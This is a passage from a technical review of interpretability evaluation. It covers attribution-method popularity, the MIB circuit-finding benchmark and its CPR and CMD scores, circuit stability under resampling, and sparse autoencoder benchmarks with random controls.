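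But fit cannot explain why one method is used more than others that work on the same networks. Grad-CAM has many close relatives, yet the dental studies used Grad-CAM 36 times, Grad-CAM++ twice, and Score-CAM and EigenCAM once each. HiResCAM, which did best in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' dead-strip experiment, appears in neither the dental nor the clinician review. That result dates only from 2024, however, and HiResCAM's maps also had problems. Grad-CAM's lead is so large that fame or convenience probably contributed to it.

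Bhati and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's popularity to its simple implementation and broad software support. For example, an early package called M3D-CAM produced the maps for three-dimensional networks. The survey supports this explanation, since ease of implementation was the most common reason for choosing a method. But popularity can also lead to more software, because programmers write packages and tutorials for methods that people already want. Libraries such as Captum also often contain many methods, so someone who has installed one can try another method with little extra work. Good software was probably necessary for a method to spread, but it doesn't explain why people chose one method over another in the same library.

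Fame is an explanation that fits the timing better. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all date from 2016 or 2017, shortly before many applied researchers began to look for explanation methods. Newcomers could then copy earlier papers in their field. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, a study of chest X-rays, partly justifies using Grad-CAM by calling it the "de facto standard for medical images". A reviewer in that field would be more likely to question an unfamiliar method than a familiar one. Being early was not enough to make a method popular, though, since the plain gradient and occlusion are three years older than Grad-CAM and much less common.

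SHAP's mathematics may have helped it become popular. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025), a review of research on predicting start-up success, describes SHAP as the new mainstream and says that researchers value its basis in game theory. SHAP appeared in more than three times as many of the 44 prediction articles as LIME, which came out a year earlier and is also easy to obtain but has no comparable uniqueness proof. SHAP also has a practical advantage, since users can combine its scores into a summary of the whole model, while LIME explains one prediction at a time. The mathematics seems to matter less for images. Integrated gradients meets formal conditions that Grad-CAM does not, yet Grad-CAM is far more common.

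Users also rarely ran checks that could have changed their minds. Al-Hammad and colleagues found that 56 of the 61 dental studies checked location or anatomical plausibility, mostly by eye, and none tested faithfulness. Only 4 of Bhati and colleagues' 32 studies measured the quality of the maps. In Fotopoulos and colleagues' review, just over half of the 371 studies reported validating the explanation in some way, but only 10 relied mainly on quantitative metrics, and those metrics mostly measured how well the model predicted. A smooth patch over the right tooth passes a visual check whether or not the network used that tooth. As long as users judge maps by eye, they will keep using methods that give tidy patches, even if a benchmark ranks those methods low.

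### Researchers moved on, but users mostly did not

Attribution has declined much more as a research topic than as a tool. In the papers from 2014 to 2020 that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, the three most common kinds of explanation all scored or marked input features. In the papers from 2023 and 2024 that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed, attribution accounted for 18%, compared with 31% for concepts and 19% for mechanistic interpretability. The two reviews covered different conferences and sorted papers differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is too large to come from the difference in sorting alone.

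Moshkovitz and colleagues' figures for single conferences show that the change was still under way.

| Conference | Attribution, earlier year | Attribution, later year | Mechanistic, earlier year | Mechanistic, later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 and 2024 | 18% | 11% | 18% | 23% |
| ICML, 2023 and 2024 | 24% | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| ICLR, 2024 and 2025 | 15% | 15% | 20% | 30% |

Mechanistic interpretability grew at all three conferences, while attribution shrank at only one. The ICML figures for 2023 seem to come from just 38 papers, so a few more or fewer would change them noticeably.

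Bad test results may have driven some researchers away from attribution, but the rise of language models explains the shift at least as well. In 2025, 23% of the explanation papers at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, were about attribution and 8% were about mechanisms. At ACL, a language conference, the shares were 9% and 27%. If the tests had been the main cause, attribution should have declined most in computer vision, because most of the famous tests used images. Instead, it declined least there. A heatmap is a natural way to explain a label for a photograph, but it is less obvious how a heatmap over a long prompt would help someone understand how a model wrote a page of text.

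Users have been slower than researchers to move away from attribution. Of the 34 people in the survey, 24 had used attribution and only 4 had used mechanistic interpretability. Many of the newer methods were designed for language models, so they often can't replace attribution for a hospital team with an image classifier or a bank with a table of loan applications. A field can therefore largely stop studying a family of methods without settling which of them work, while people outside the field keep using the ones they know.

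Researchers have also found a second use for some attribution methods in the newer research. Integrated gradients, which never rivalled Grad-CAM on medical images, now helps them estimate which connections inside a language model matter for a task, and a shared benchmark compares it with other methods for that purpose.

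## What has a shared benchmark shown about methods for finding circuits?

Researchers later also used integrated gradients to search for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out particular tasks. By 2025 there were many ways to search for circuits, and Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare them under the same conditions. MIB came two years after ACDC, an early automatic search method, whereas large-scale rankings of attribution methods took about ten years to appear.

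### Patching a model in the middle of a sentence

Much of the research on circuits uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word here is "Mary". Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does this well. It has 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

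To find out which heads matter, researchers write a second version of the sentence. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second "John" with a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". This version gives the model no basis for predicting "Mary" over "John".

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the altered sentence and saves one head's output, then runs the model on the original sentence with the saved output in place of the head's own. The usual measure is the logit difference m, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If m is 4 for the original sentence and 3 after patching, the head accounts for 1 of the 4 points. This is occlusion inside the network, with the saved output in place of a grey square.

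Patching one head at a time can give a misleading measure of how much each head matters. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads for this task and found "name mover" heads, as well as backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. Patching a name mover therefore changes the output less than its normal role would suggest. Using ordinary patching, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When they also held later components at their original values, so that the backups could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

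Patching is also slow, because each component needs its own run of the model. Researchers often want to score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small has around ten thousand edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

### The faster variants

In 2023 Neel Nanda described attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each component's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m with respect to that activation. This is input times gradient applied to activations inside the network, with the altered sentence as the reference input. Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the idea to edges in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

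New variants then appeared, much as they had for attribution. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov created EAP-IG by adding integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path between the two sentences. Another version follows a path between internal activations instead of inputs. RelP (2025) changes the backward-pass rules, as layer-wise relevance propagation does. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

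Other methods learn a mask. Edge pruning, for example, gives every edge a number between 0 (patched) and 1 (left alone), and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent so that the model keeps its behaviour with as few edges as possible. This takes longer, but it tests edges in combination, so it may detect backups.

To check a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Before 2025, some measured the logit difference, while others counted matching answers or used KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They also differed in what they substituted for the components outside the circuit, and each team chose its own circuit size. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit, reports that researchers have to combine several codebases to compare methods.

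### What MIB holds fixed

MIB fixes the models, tasks, altered inputs and scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

| Task for finding circuits | What the model must do | Private test examples |
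|---|---|---|
| IOI | name the person who receives something | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 1,000 for each operation |
| Multiple choice | pick the letter next to a colour named in the prompt | 50 |
| ARC | answer school science questions | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |

Researchers develop their methods on public data, then upload either a score for every component or nine circuits that range in size from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The organisers' software tests these on examples the researchers have not seen, and the results go on a public leaderboard. ImageNet worked in a similar way. For IOI, the unseen examples contain names and objects that do not occur in the public test or training data.

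The benchmark has two tracks. One concerns circuits, and the other concerns where a model stores a particular piece of information.

### Two scores for the same circuit

Both circuit scores start from a measure of faithfulness, f. If C is the circuit, N the whole model and ∅ the empty circuit, then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit takes its value from the altered input. An f of 0 means the circuit preserves none of the model's preference for the right answer, and 1 means it preserves all of it. f can also exceed 1, because some components of the full model push towards the wrong answer, and a circuit that leaves them out will have a larger logit difference in favor of "Mary" than the model does.

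The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and lower is better. The two scores can conflict, as two hypothetical methods show.

| Share of the model in the circuit | f for method A | f for method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
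| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| **CMD** | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The area is the sum of the averages of neighbouring values, each multiplied by the distance between the two sizes. This gives 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90 for A and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.05 for B. CMD applies the same calculation to each value's distance from 1, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10 for A and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.15 for B. Method B therefore has the better CPR, while method A has the better CMD, for which lower is better.

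Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the components that make a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance. CMD is therefore closer to faithfulness in the usual sense. CPR can exceed 1 only if some circuit scores higher than the full model, so any CPR above 1 partly reflects what the circuit left out.

### What the scores showed

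Circuit methods clearly beat a random ranking, which several well-known attribution methods had failed to do in ROAR. Random circuits had a CMD, where lower is better, of 0.68 to 0.75, depending on the model and task. The version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs scored between 0.00 and 0.22.

The benefit of integrated gradients depended on which score was used. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than plain EAP in all eleven columns of the results (addition and subtraction share one). On CMD, it did better than plain EAP in four columns, tied in four and did worse in three.

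EAP and EAP-IG approximate exact patching, yet EAP-IG had the higher CPR in two of the three pairs of model and task for which the organisers report a CPR for exact patching. EAP-IG scored higher for Qwen on IOI (1.63 to 1.21) and on multiple choice (1.16 to 0.85), while exact patching scored higher for GPT-2 on IOI (2.30 to 1.85). A circuit is a set of edges, and measuring each edge exactly on its own does not show what the edges will do together.

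EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 and CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 on IOI can't describe the same circuits, because if f averages 1.85, it must lie at least 0.85 from 1 on average. One set of edge scores can produce both results. Choosing the edges with the most positive scores drops those that favour the wrong answer and raises CPR, while choosing the edges with the largest scores of either sign keeps them and lowers CMD. Someone who reads that EAP-IG does well on both metrics might easily assume that it has found a single circuit that does well on both.

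The organisers then used MIB for a contest at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for finding circuits. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, mainly combined existing methods. Their best entry, a "hybrid ensemble", averages the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also controlled the mix of positive and negative edges. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

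The table shows the three pairs that all entrants were expected to cover.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen multiple choice | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Qwen multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
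| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Dropping unstable edges | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

Path scoring would have looked excellent in a paper that tested only GPT-2 on IOI, the field's favourite example, but its CMD on the same task in Qwen was not far from random.

Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method depended on the score. Mondorf and colleagues report that, on the private test set, the ensemble raised the average CPR from EAP-IG's 1.59 to 1.83 but left the average CMD at 0.03. CMD was already so close to zero on these tasks that only CPR had much room to improve, and it rose because the circuits overshot the full model's performance by more. The ensemble has results for only three of the eleven columns, and the organisers did not measure running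 time. Mondorf and colleagues also could not precisely reproduce the older methods' published scores on the public test set.

### Do faithful circuits contain the right edges?

A high f shows that a circuit behaves like the model, but not that it contains the edges the model normally uses. Checking the edges requires a model whose circuit is known. InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, supplies small transformers trained so that chosen components carry out each step of a task and the rest have no effect. MIB includes one of these models. A method's score on it is the probability that the method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside the circuit, so guessing should score about 0.5.

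The version of EAP-IG that averages over activations scored highest, at 0.81. The version that averages over inputs, which Mondorf and colleagues call the best of the original methods overall, scored 0.71, the lowest of the five methods tested, excluding random ranking. A version of EAP that replaces activations with their average, rather than with their value on the altered input, scored 0.78, but its CMD for GPT-2 on IOI was 0.29, about ten times that of ordinary EAP.

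InterpBench is only one artificial network, which is too little to overturn the main ranking, and the results list no InterpBench scores for the contest entries. But it is the only part of MIB that checks the edges directly, and the methods rank quite differently on it. One likely reason for the difference is that MIB computes f by patching in values from the altered input. Methods that search with the same kind of patching have an advantage on f that they don't have on InterpBench.

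### Finding where a model stores a fact

The other track tests claims about what a component stores. For example, a person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the units to the tens, and a researcher might suspect that some layer of a model stores whether to carry. The researcher turns the layer's activations into a set of features, picks the features that should hold the carry, and replaces their values with those from a sum that needs no carry. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 91 to 81. The score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the predicted answer.

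Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that learns from examples of such swaps which directions in the activations hold the information. The main alternative learns a mask that selects from a ready-made list of features, which can be raw neurons (single numbers in the activation) or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The scores below are averages over layers.

| Information and model | DAS | Mask over neurons | Mask over SAE latents | Swapping the whole activation |
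|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Position of the right answer, Llama-3.1 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Carried one, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Carried one, Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

DAS had the highest average of the original methods in 13 of 14 cases. The exception was the carried 1 in Gemma-2, which no method found reliably. SAE latents did worse than raw neurons in all 12 cases where both were tested, by 1 to 12 points. Counting only each method's best layer, the latents were one point ahead in three cases and behind in the rest. This was a bad result for SAEs, because if each latent stood for one concept, a mask should find good features more easily among latents than among neurons.

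One team entered this track in 2025, with two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS. On Llama-3.1, the methods raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues treat this gain with caution because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any variable, even one the model does not contain. The high score may therefore reflect what the added steps learned rather than a variable in the model. Running the methods on a model with random weights, as in the 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps, would help to distinguish these explanations.

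### Who used the benchmark in 2026?

The leaderboard stayed open after the contest, and a method called MAttr soon got a much higher score. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which learns one importance score per component. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring components, patches the others, and adjusts the scores to make the right answer more likely. MAttr's average CPR on the private test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

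An average f of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer, on average, several times as strongly as the model they are supposed to explain. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. With MIB's ten sizes, the circuit holding half the model gets 40% of the weight, while the circuit holding 1% gets 0.75%. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just because f has to reach 1 when the circuit includes everything. Arora and colleagues therefore added a score called compactness, which gives small circuits more weight and measures only whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. MAttr did well on it too, though integrated gradients was slightly ahead for some kinds of component.

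A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested MAttr's published circuits on the public data and found that most of its lead in CPR came from overshoot. Their figures work out to an average CMD of about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. Random circuits had scored about 0.7 in the organisers' tests, so by CMD the leaderboard's top method may be worse than chance. But MAttr's f rose earlier than JuntaLearner's as circuits grew, so it does find something.

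JuntaLearner's inventors also had a method to promote, and they introduced new scores with it. "Kill" measures how much of the ability disappears when one patches the circuit itself, and "net" subtracts the damage to other tasks. On their own 15 pairs of model and task, JuntaLearner beat MAttr on kill in 12 and on net in 13, while MAttr won on faithfulness in 8. They attribute these results to training, since MAttr trains by patching everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit, as the kill test does.

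*Beyond Patching* presents the match between its search and the usual test as an advantage. The match will raise the score, f, but f is only a proxy, and a method can raise it in ways that have little to do with how the model works. Image classifiers are also trained for the score used to evaluate them on ImageNet, but correct labels were the actual goal there.

Exact patching also did better in this comparison than in MIB's. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by its signed scores, it nearly matched JuntaLearner with standard settings on all three of their measures (0.64 against 0.65 on kill). When they ranked heads by the absolute size of the scores, it dropped to 0.56 on kill. The choice between signed and absolute scores, which many papers would leave to an appendix, therefore made more difference than the choice between the two methods.

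Other papers from 2026 varied widely in how much they used MIB. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ran RelP on MIB's Llama tasks and got the best CMD on three and the second best on the other two. It could copy the other methods' scores from the original MIB results only because the benchmark fixes the test conditions. But copying scores also let weak versions of old methods persist in metric learning. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning and re-running the older methods.

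*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applied CPR and MIB's ten circuit sizes to its own task, which tests a model's tendency to drift towards a number it has just seen. EAP-IG beat EAP in seven of eight comparisons, consistent with MIB's results, and the study then relied on EAP-IG. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also used EAP-IG, but followed a 2024 rule for choosing circuits, which selects the smallest one that keeps at least 85% of the behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) introduced a search method and scored it on GPT-2 small with its own measure based on KL divergence.

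These papers are too few to estimate an adoption rate, but they suggest that MIB has become a common reference but not a requirement. Applied studies are using a method that did well on MIB, while the same can't be said of expected gradients, which LATEC recommended. Researchers can still publish a new method without testing it on MIB, and those who do test on it tend to add a score of their own.

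### Small models and short answers

All of MIB's circuit tasks end in a short answer that is right or wrong, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. In late 2026 people want explanations of much larger models that write long programs and act over many steps. The benchmark is hard to extend to these cases because patching needs pairs of inputs that differ in one controlled way. *Beyond Patching* notes that such pairs are easy to write for templates like IOI and much harder for natural text or behaviour with several steps. *CircuitKIT* gives the same difficulty as the reason research has mostly stayed with a few standard tasks.

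MIB's circuit track also tests only how well a method locates the heads and edges in a circuit. Working out what each one does is a separate step that still mostly requires a person. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no benchmark for this step and built one from InterpBench's models, where the correct explanation of each component is known.

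### The circuit changes with the sample

MIB scores the circuits that a method produces from one training set with one group of settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether the same method would find the same circuit again. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, using IOI and two other standard tasks. For each, they resampled the original dataset 100 times and repeated the whole search on each new dataset.

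Méloux and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. Two circuits of 25 edges each would have about that overlap if they shared 18. Rewording the prompts reduced overlap less, to an average of 0.80. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but most papers do not report this figure.

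The variation comes partly from the approximation and partly from the model. When the team patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average size. With EAP, the variation was often larger than the average. Better approximations would therefore help, but the sample will still determine whether the circuit includes an edge that matters for some sentences and not others.

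Changing the settings had a larger effect. In one test, the model had to continue a sentence with a year later than the one in the sentence. In the instruction-tuned Llama, EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges with one group of settings and a circuit of 10 edges with another. The two circuits had only three edges in common, an overlap of 0.086. Their difference in size limits the overlap, but the larger circuit could have contained all 10 edges of the smaller one. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 19% and 20% of the inputs.

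Some of the other circuits in the study were poor. On IOI, the Llama circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so their instability matters less. Méloux and colleagues also tested only EAP and its relatives. Nikankin and colleagues' success in the 2025 contest suggests that resampling can help, since dropping unstable edges brought their circuits closer to the model on several tasks. But a benchmark that scores only behaviour would rate the circuits of 28 and 10 edges as practically equal, and a researcher who wanted to know how the model compares years would still have to choose between them.

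## Can the benchmarks for sparse autoencoders tell good ones from bad?

MIB compared SAE latents with other ways of locating a known piece of information in a model, and raw neurons did better than the latents. It did not compare SAE designs with each other. Researchers have published several new designs since 2023, each supposed to learn a better dictionary, and they need benchmarks to find out which ones do.

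### How an SAE works

At each layer, the language model Gemma-2-2B represents a word or word fragment as a list of 2,304 numbers. Many researchers think such a model represents far more than 2,304 concepts, each as its own direction in the space of activations, and that these directions overlap. This idea, the superposition hypothesis, would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the individual directions.

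Its first part, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of latent values z, most of them zero. Its second part, the decoder, stores one direction for each latent. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its latent's value and adding up the results:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ zᵢ

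The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages the SAE from using many latents at once. Training does not specify which concepts the latents should represent.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions, with values 3 and 4, or from the last one alone, with value 5. If λ is 1, the penalty is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. The penalty also leads the SAE to understate how active the concept is, because lowering the latent from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.5.

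The inventors of Gated SAEs set out to correct this understatement, and other designs followed.

| Design | Year | Fault it was meant to fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 2024 | the penalty makes active latents too weak | decide whether a latent is active separately from how active it is |
| TopK | 2024 | the penalty controls sparsity only indirectly | drop the penalty and keep the k largest latents for each input |
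| JumpReLU | 2024 | latents stay slightly active when they should be off | learn a threshold for each latent and set lower values to zero |
| BatchTopK | 2024 | TopK uses as many latents for simple inputs as for complex ones | keep the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs |
| Matryoshka | 2025 | in large dictionaries, narrow latents take over parts of general ones | train nested dictionaries, each of which must rebuild the activation alone |

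### Reconstruction against sparsity

Early papers compared designs mainly on two numbers. One is L0, the average number of active latents per input. The other is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (variance of x)

Reconstruction gets easier as more latents become active, so researchers plotted reconstruction quality against the number of active latents and judged a design better if its curve was higher. The JumpReLU paper even has "improving reconstruction fidelity" in its title.

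This gave SAE researchers a score that everyone accepted and could compute, which attribution researchers had lacked. But an SAE can improve its score by making a mistake. Suppose a model represents the word "dog" with two directions, one for "animal" and one for "dog". An accurate SAE needs two active latents to reconstruct this representation. Another SAE could build the "animal" direction into its "dog" latent, switch its "animal" latent off for dogs, and get the same reconstruction from one latent. It would score as sparser, although its "animal" latent would mean "animal other than a dog". David Chanin and colleagues described this fault in 2024 and called it feature absorption.

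### Eight metrics instead of one

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, added tests of what researchers might want to do with the latents. SAEBench has eight metrics.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Core | how well the SAE rebuilds activations, and how much the model's predictions suffer when it runs on the rebuilt ones |
| Sparse probing | whether one or a few latents are enough to classify texts, for example by language or profession |
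| Autointerp | whether one language model can predict when a latent is active from another language model's description of it |
| Absorption | whether narrow latents switch off general ones |
| RAVEL | whether editing latents changes one fact about a city, such as its country, and leaves other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier |
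| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether deleting latents harms the classifier for one profession but not those for others |
| Unlearning | whether deleting latents removes chosen knowledge from the model |

For SCR, researchers might train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then delete the latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. If the deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 69%, and unbiased training would have produced 90%, the score is 0.3 because the deletion closed 9 points of a 30-point gap. For TPP, if deleting latents lowers the target classifier's accuracy by 10 points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 2 points on average, the score is 0.08.

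The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs, trained on two language models, with seven designs, three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity. SAEBench's main finding was that better scores on the usual proxy metrics did not reliably bring better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than others on the usual metrics, but Karvonen and colleagues report that they were substantially better at keeping concepts apart, and that this advantage grew with dictionary size. Among SAEs with about 65,000 latents and moderate sparsity, a Matryoshka design led on five of the eight metrics despite middling reconstruction.

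ImageNet's organisers could rely on a single score because the alternative scores agreed with it. The SAEBench team found that the best SAE depended on the task, and declined to combine their eight scores into one number because that would hide the trade-offs. This was the honest choice, but it means that a new design can come first on any of the eight.

### Do SAEs beat simple rivals?

Researchers need to compare SAEs with simpler methods that do the same job, because a ranking of SAEs alone can't show whether the best one is any good.

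In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used SAE latents with plain logistic regression on the model's raw activations, across 113 classification tasks. They included conditions in which a short list of meaningful latents ought to help, such as few labelled examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that the SAE probes did worse in all of these conditions.

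In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), SAEs did worse than simple methods both at detecting a concept in a text and at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that the concept appears in its answers. The simplest alternative for steering is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Another simple method, the difference of means, takes the average activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. Researchers can add the resulting direction to the model's activations or use it to detect the concept.

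Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since partly rebutted the steering result in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled examples to select and label SAE latents, which then steered almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. So at least part of the problem in AxBench was choosing the right latent, not the dictionary itself. But a user who has labelled examples could also compute a difference of means in a few seconds without training an SAE, so there is less reason to use the latents even though they can steer well.

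### Random controls

The 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps compared maps from trained and randomised networks. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs by training them on language models whose weights were still random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the result as evidence that SAEs find features even where a model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues originally titled their paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". In a later version, they attributed the result to the scores instead and changed the title to "Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers".

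The later title is fairer. A random model still receives different numbers for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", so its activations carry information about which word is in the input. If a latent is active on "Tuesday", that description is accurate and will get a good autointerp score. The score shows that someone can describe the latent, but the model may not have learned the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. One control had a decoder frozen at random directions. Another had a frozen encoder, so only the decoder and the thresholds could learn. In the "soft-frozen" control, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more. In the team's main comparison, the controls scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against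 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL.

Those figures come from more than one control. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
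| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The headline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder supplies the RAVEL score and does badly on probing. No control matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

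The soft-frozen control is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction that training favours (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these latents can still learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by raising the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, which caps the second cosine at about 0.31. The RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score to 0.64.

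Chanin ran two more controls that help explain the results. In one, he shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that every latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction. In the other, he made all the weights random and chose a threshold that kept the same number of latents active. The "113-task probing" row below uses Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks.

| Metric | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
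|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| 113-task probing | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins an SAE's reconstructions but had no effect on probing or autointerp scores, because these metrics depend only on when latents are active. A frozen decoder is therefore a poor control for probing. A frozen encoder is a better one, and with five latents it scored 0.73, close to the 0.74 of Chanin's fully random SAE. Random latents do this well because, among tens of thousands, a few will track almost any concept by chance. In practice, the five-latent probing scale runs from about 0.74 to 0.86 rather than from 0.5 to 1, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks.

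All six metrics did distinguish the trained SAE from the fully random one. Korznikov and colleagues argue only that a good score may be necessary but is not sufficient evidence of meaningful latents. They call their work a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs, and ask researchers to report the three controls with every new SAE design. This would require three extra training runs per design, each taking about 12 hours on a single processor in their set-up.

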